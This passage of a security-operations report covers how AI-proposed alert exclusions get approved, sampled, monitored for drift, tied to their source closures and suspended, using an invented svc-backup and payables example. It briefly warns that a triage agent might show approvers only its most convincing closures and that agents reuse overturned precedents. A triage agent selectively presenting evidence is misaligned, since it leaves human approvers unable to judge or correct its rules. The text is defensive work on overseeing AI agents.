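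Lecomte acknowledges that this adds too much work for some organisations. When he wrote, it also covered only some Microsoft products, because Sentinel accepted changes from outside software but Defender XDR's tuning rules and Defender for Identity's exclusions did not. A team that wanted every change reviewed had to let those products create incidents and then close them in Sentinel. Lecomte thought the approvals and the record were worth the inconvenience. Elastic Security Labs' *Product Updates* announces that Elastic now records every change to a detection rule and can reverse it with one click. This gives smaller teams a similar record without a repository, but it doesn't require anyone to review a change first.

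### What the approver needs to see

An approver needs the evidence behind a rule change as well as its text, because the text is often not enough to judge the change. To check their method, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran had one person examine 120 revisions of detection rules, and in 27 cases that person couldn't tell from the changed text whether the revision had narrowed the rule. About 31% of the exclusions they detected only added a value to an existing list, which may be a single-line change.

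| What the request should contain | The final svc-backup rule | What the approver can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source closures | Links to the 69 supporting closures and to the five others under the same detection rule | Whether the evidence explains the activity, and whether the process left out awkward cases |
| Who made them | 60 by a triage agent, nine by two analysts | How many separate judgements there were |
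| Exact condition | Account svc-backup, the backup program with a valid signature, oldest snapshot only | Whether it matches what the closers actually found harmless |
| Detections lost | The 69 alerts from the back test, and the alerts from each replay with and without the rule | What an intruder could do unseen, and which other detections would still fire |
| Trial | 70 alerts marked by the earlier version, including the deletion on Tuesday afternoon | Whether the final condition leaves unusual uses visible |
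| End date and owner | 90 days; the engineer responsible for backups | Who will have to justify renewing it |

A request to approve a rule should open with the detections that would be lost, in a sentence such as "An intruder who controls the backup program could delete the oldest snapshots one at a time without raising this alert." Opening with "96% fewer alerts" encourages a quick approval. The approver, not the agent, should choose which closures to recheck, because the agent might show only the most convincing ones.

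An approval should cover only the exact version of the rule in the request, including its expiry date, because settings can later change by accident. On LimaCharlie's platform, for example, disabling a false positive rule through the API without resending its other settings also erases its expiry date. If someone later re-enables the rule, it has no expiry date, even if the approver accepted it for only 90 days.

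Someone who closed none of the source cases should approve the rule. The analyst who closed the two afternoon alerts already believed that svc-backup was harmless and would probably approve the exclusion for the same reason. Analysts also benefit from a shorter queue, which makes it harder for them to judge their own proposals neutrally. Separating the roles protects against a stolen account as well, because an intruder with one analyst's password could record a false closure but couldn't approve the rule.

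A four-eyes system typically stops the author of a change from approving it. When an agent writes the rule, the agent is the author, so the analyst whose closures prompted the rule can still approve it. To prevent this, the deployment software has to compare the approver with the names on the source closures. If everyone on a small team has closed some of the cases, an engineer from outside the SOC can approve the rule instead. A second agent with the same model and case history is a poor substitute because it is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

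A team can use the method from Anthropic's experiment to check whether its approvers read the requests. Every few weeks, someone submits a plausible proposal with a serious flaw, such as an exclusion for a whole account when the evidence covers only one program, and makes sure it can't reach production. If approvers accept most of these proposals, the team should send them fewer requests or make each one easier to judge.

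## Checking what an active rule hides and withdrawing it

Once the svc-backup exclusion is active, ordinary backups raise no alerts, so analysts record no new closures that could expose a mistake. The company has to collect that evidence deliberately. It can save every match the rule suppresses, have someone investigate a random sample, and treat the results as new closures.

A rule that closes alerts keeps a record of what it matched, but an exclusion leaves only the original events. To review an exclusion, the company needs to run a daily search with the same condition and save each match, along with the events around it, before the logs expire. According to Microsoft's 2024 description of its endpoint product, alerts that a suppression rule resolves stay in the queue's resolved section and in the API, while alerts that it hides disappear from both. Resolving alerts is therefore the better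 setting for a team that wants to review its suppressions.

### Reviewing a random share

Suppose a rule suppresses k malicious matches and each match has a probability p of going to a reviewer. The reviewer receives none of them with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Share reviewed | 3 malicious matches | 10 malicious matches | 45 malicious matches |
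|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 90% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 88% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Some companies already review about 5% of their alerts. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) reports that analysts at Intezer, which sells an AI triage system, check a random 5% of everything the system processes. Tevet says this measures quality to within two percentage points. That is precise enough for overall accuracy, but like Elastic's agreement rate, it reveals little about missed attacks when they are rare.

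Reviewing 5% of an exclusion's matches would probably miss a quiet attack. The intruder who used r.novak's account copied files on three evenings. If an exclusion had hidden all three, the company would have had a 14% chance of reviewing at least one at that rate, and it would have had to review 54% of the matches for a 90% chance. A low rate also delays discovery. If the intruder copied files every evening, the first match a reviewer saw would be the 20th on average at a 5% rate, and the second at 50%.

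Reviewing half of all matches would undo much of the rule's benefit, so the company should use a high rate only where an attack would do the most damage. The svc-backup exclusion suppresses about 69 alerts a month. Suppose nine of them concern servers that hold payroll and customer data. Reviewing all nine and 5% of the other 60 takes 12 reviews a month. If the company instead spread those 12 reviews evenly over all 69 matches, it would have only a 44% chance of seeing at least one of three malicious deletions on the sensitive servers. Under the first plan, however, three malicious deletions on other servers would have an 86% chance of all escaping review. The inventory job produces one match a month, so the company can review every match.

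*AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) describes how the security company InfoGuard varies its review rates in a similar way. Its software groups cases by sensor type and criticality and sets a review quota for each group, with much higher rates for critical cases. It picks the cases at random each week so that nobody can influence the selection. Under this method, a SOC reviews more cases where errors become frequent and fewer where quality stays high. InfoGuard applies the method to analyses written with AI, and Bortoluzzi doesn't publish the quotas or the results.

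These methods come from factory inspection, which tolerates some defects. Peters and Hencinski (2021), in *How to measure SOC quality*, describe how Expel uses ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting batches of goods. In their example, inspectors check 20 of about 500 alerts a day, and the batch passes with up to four defects. Expel corrects each defect it finds. That pass mark would still be too lenient for a suppression rule, because one confirmed attack among the reviewed matches is reason enough to suspend the rule. Bortoluzzi puts missed serious incidents in their own class with a very small tolerance, so that a good average can't hide them.

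The figures in the table hold only if the reviewer recognises every attack. With 5% of matches reviewed, the chance of catching at least one of ten malicious matches falls from 40% to 26% if the reviewer recognises only 60% of attacks. The reviewer therefore shouldn't see the old disposition, the comments or the reason for the rule, because they all suggest that the activity is harmless. One way to hide them is to put the match into the ordinary queue as if it were a new alert. If a triage agent does the review, it needs to work without access to past cases.

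A benign result is a new, independently checked closure that can support renewing the rule. But reviewing 5% of the svc-backup matches produces only about ten results in 90 days. Even if all ten are benign, up to 26% of the suppressed matches could be malicious, by the same calculation as for a run of benign closures.

Elastic advises watching missed true positives more closely than queue reduction, which requires someone to look for attacks among the closed alerts. Elastic doesn't explain how to do this, and the success metric it names is the time analysts save. A team can estimate how many attacks it missed by reviewing a random sample of the closed alerts and dividing the number of attacks found by the share reviewed. One attack found in a 5% sample suggests about 20 in total, although an estimate based on a single case is very rough. A report of zero missed attacks should also state how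 many closed alerts the team reviewed, since a team that reviews none will always report zero.

### Signs that a rule hides too much

Software can also compare every suppressed match with the ones that justified the rule. For this, the company saves the usual hosts, command lines, hours and daily counts when it approves the rule. Unusual matches then go to a reviewer in addition to the random share.

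| Sign | Possible harmless cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A match on a new host | The company added a server | The asset register and the date someone installed the backup program |
| A changed command line | A software update | Whether the command changed on all servers after the update |
| Growing volume | Disks are filling up | Whether the growth comes from many servers or one |
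| Another detection fires on the excluded account | Maintenance work set off both | All the suppressed matches for that account, in the same case |

The most useful fields to watch are the ones the rule's condition leaves out. Every match for the svc-backup exclusion has the same account and signed program, but the server and hour can vary, and a change in either may be the only visible difference between a backup and an intrusion.

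The company needs a limit on the daily number of suppressed alerts that ordinary variation rarely exceeds. The exclusion suppresses about 2.3 alerts a day. If the deletions were independent of each other, a day with eight or more would occur by chance about once a year, so eight is a reasonable starting limit. Backups on a shared schedule may cluster, in which case the company should set the limit from its own records. A fall to zero also deserves attention because it may mean that the company has replaced the backup program and that the exclusion now benefits only an intruder.

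An alert from another detection is the strongest of these signs because it doesn't depend on the suppressed one. In the replayed ransomware attack, the first version of the exclusion hid the snapshot deletion, but mass renaming under svc-backup still raised an alert. An analyst who sees only the renaming alert may not know that the exclusion exists. The case system should therefore list every active rule that names the account and show what each one has recently suppressed.

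Someone can also widen a rule after its approval. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced a public detection rule for programs that load vss_ps.dll, a Windows component for working with shadow copies. For the first 15 months, each of its exclusions named a specific program. In October 2022, a maintainer excluded three whole folders, including both of the Program Files folders where Windows applications are normally installed. The rule includes a comment that users should replace "Program Files" with the exact applications they need, but the exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later. Of the rule's 27 exclusions, 24 were still in force, and maintainers had only changed the spelling of the other three.

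Counting exclusions wouldn't reliably reveal this kind of change. In another rule, a maintainer replaced the exclusions for two named programs with a single pattern that covered an entire folder. The rule then had fewer exclusions but ignored more activity. Comparing the suppressed matches before and after the edit would show the difference.

A team with hundreds of old exclusions can review them in Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's order, starting with broad exclusions that an intruder can match without special privileges. These made up 12% of the file-path values in the public collection. Narrow exclusions on protected paths, another 18%, can wait. This order identifies the exclusions that would help an intruder most, but not the ones that rest on wrongly closed cases.

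### Linking each rule to its closures

Each learned rule should store the identifiers of its supporting closures and the minimum evidence it required. When someone overturns one of those closures, software can recalculate the support and suspend the rule if too little remains.

Suppose the invented company has a detection rule that raises an alert when someone sets a mailbox to forward messages outside the company. Between January and March, the rule raises four alerts about the shared mailbox "payables". Analysts close all four as benign positives because the finance team sends invoices to an outside scanning service. The destination addresses differ, so the tuning process proposes excluding the entire mailbox, and the company applies the exclusion on 2 April.

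On 10 June, a supplier asks about an unpaid invoice. Investigators find that an intruder set up the third and fourth forwards and change both closures to true positive. The process requires at least three benign closures and a benign share of at least 90%.

| Change to the four closures | Benign | True positive | Benign share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 100% | The rule stays active |
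| One becomes undetermined | 3 | 0 | 100% | The rule stays active |
| One becomes a true positive | 3 | 1 | 75% | Suspended |
| Two become undetermined | 2 | 0 | 100% | Suspended, because two closures are too few |
| **Two become true positives** | **2** | **2** | **50%** | **Suspended on both counts** |

With two true positives on record, the process can't propose the same exclusion again until it has 18 benign closures, 16 more than it has now. A narrower rule for forwards to the scanning service's own address would be better, but only two closures support it so far.

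A team should suspend any rule when one of its source closures turns out to be an attack, whatever percentage of the others were benign, because a long benign history can outweigh confirmed attacks. A person should then decide whether a narrower version is safe.

Suspending the rule brings the alerts back and keeps the rule's text, which investigators need to find out what it hid. In Red Canary, for example, changing a customization's status to "Inactive" turns it off without deleting it.

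*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such links help with a related problem. In simulated conversations, an AI agent publishes software and other items, and remembers which ones passed verification. A later notice reports that something has failed, such as a revoked signing key, but doesn't list the items that depend on it. An agent with an ordinary memory published 62% of the items that had failed because of such a dependency. Giving the ordinary memory access to every stored record reduced this to 25%.

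Tether, a research system, records what each verdict depends on when it saves the verdict. If any of those dependencies fails, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and has to check the item again. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the affected items. Discarding every remembered verdict after any failure was equally safe but required 32% more checks. The equivalent for a security team, suspending all learned rules whenever someone overturns a closure, would flood the queue.

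Tether depended on recording the links at the right time. When one conversation described a dependency and a separate one contained the verdict, the agent published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the affected items. A tuning process should therefore save the closure identifiers as it writes the rule. An agent that has to reconstruct them months later may miss some, and a rule with a missing link stays active after its evidence has failed.

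### Re-examining suppressed matches and later closures

The company first has to investigate everything the payables exclusion suppressed between 2 April and 10 June. A random sample is no longer enough, because the investigators know an intruder used this mailbox. If the exclusion hid 11 forwards and the logs for some are gone, the company should record those forwards as undetermined.

The wrong closures may also have influenced other cases. In May, a triage agent closed an alert about an unusual sign-in to payables and cited the third closure as precedent. An analyst later closed an alert about forwarding from the payroll mailbox with the comment "same as payables, already excluded". The agent then cited the sign-in case when it closed another case. The company has to trace every such link, reopen all three cases, and recalculate any rule that relies on them.

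Some connections will be less clear. *TRACE* (2026), a study of memory shared by several agents, applies explicit withdrawals directly but checks suspected connections against the original evidence. A confirmed change of destination can invalidate recommendations for the old one, but a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary just because they share a topic. Likewise, the company can immediately reopen cases that cite an overturned closure, but check other cases about the payables mailbox before changing their dispositions.

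A triage agent's written explanation may not mention every precedent it read. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends logging which memories an agent retrieved and linking them to the conclusions and actions that followed. With that log, a team can find every case where the agent read the third closure. But the list may be long. With Elastic's Pattern Finder, one wrong closure could appear in the history of every verdict under the same detection rule for a month. The team can rerun those cases without the overturned closures and first review those where the verdict changes.

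Overturned closures should stay in the record with their new status. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a memory system that marks replaced records as "superseded" and can mark records that depend on them as "needs verification". The text remains available for questions about the past. The approach comes from truth maintenance systems, programs from the 1970s that tracked the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when those reasons failed. When the researchers turned off the step that updates dependent records, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They supplied the links between records by hand, so the test doesn't show whether software could find them.

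The company would mark the sign-in case in its record as needing verification as soon as someone overturned the third closure. Until a person has checked the case, no tuning process should count it and no triage agent should use it as a precedent. If the company discovers that an intruder controlled an analyst's account, it should mark every case closed under that analyst's name the same way, starting from the earliest date the intruder could have taken over the account.

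### Reopening a threat in Red Canary

Red Canary keeps suppressed threats viewable, with the agent's explanation attached. A customer that wants a blind review should remove the explanation first, since it gives the agent's reasons for thinking the activity needs no attention.

Reopening a threat doesn't fully reverse its suppression. Red Canary's *Manage Suppressed Threats*, which now calls the service Zscaler MDR, says that a reopened threat stays out of reports and statistics. The monthly figures will omit any real attack a customer finds this way, so the customer needs to count those attacks separately.

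Reopening a threat also doesn't trigger automation that starts when Red Canary publishes a threat. For example, if a customer's playbook pages the on-call analyst and isolates the affected laptop upon publication, it won't run when someone reopens a suppressed threat, and the laptop will stay connected until a person acts. The written procedure for reopening a threat should include running those steps by hand.

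In its support documentation, Red Canary tells customers to review the agent's explicit instructions after reopening a threat, so that the agent doesn't suppress similar threats. Reopening a threat doesn't deactivate the instruction that suppressed it, so customers should also check the inferred instructions, which are on a separate tab.
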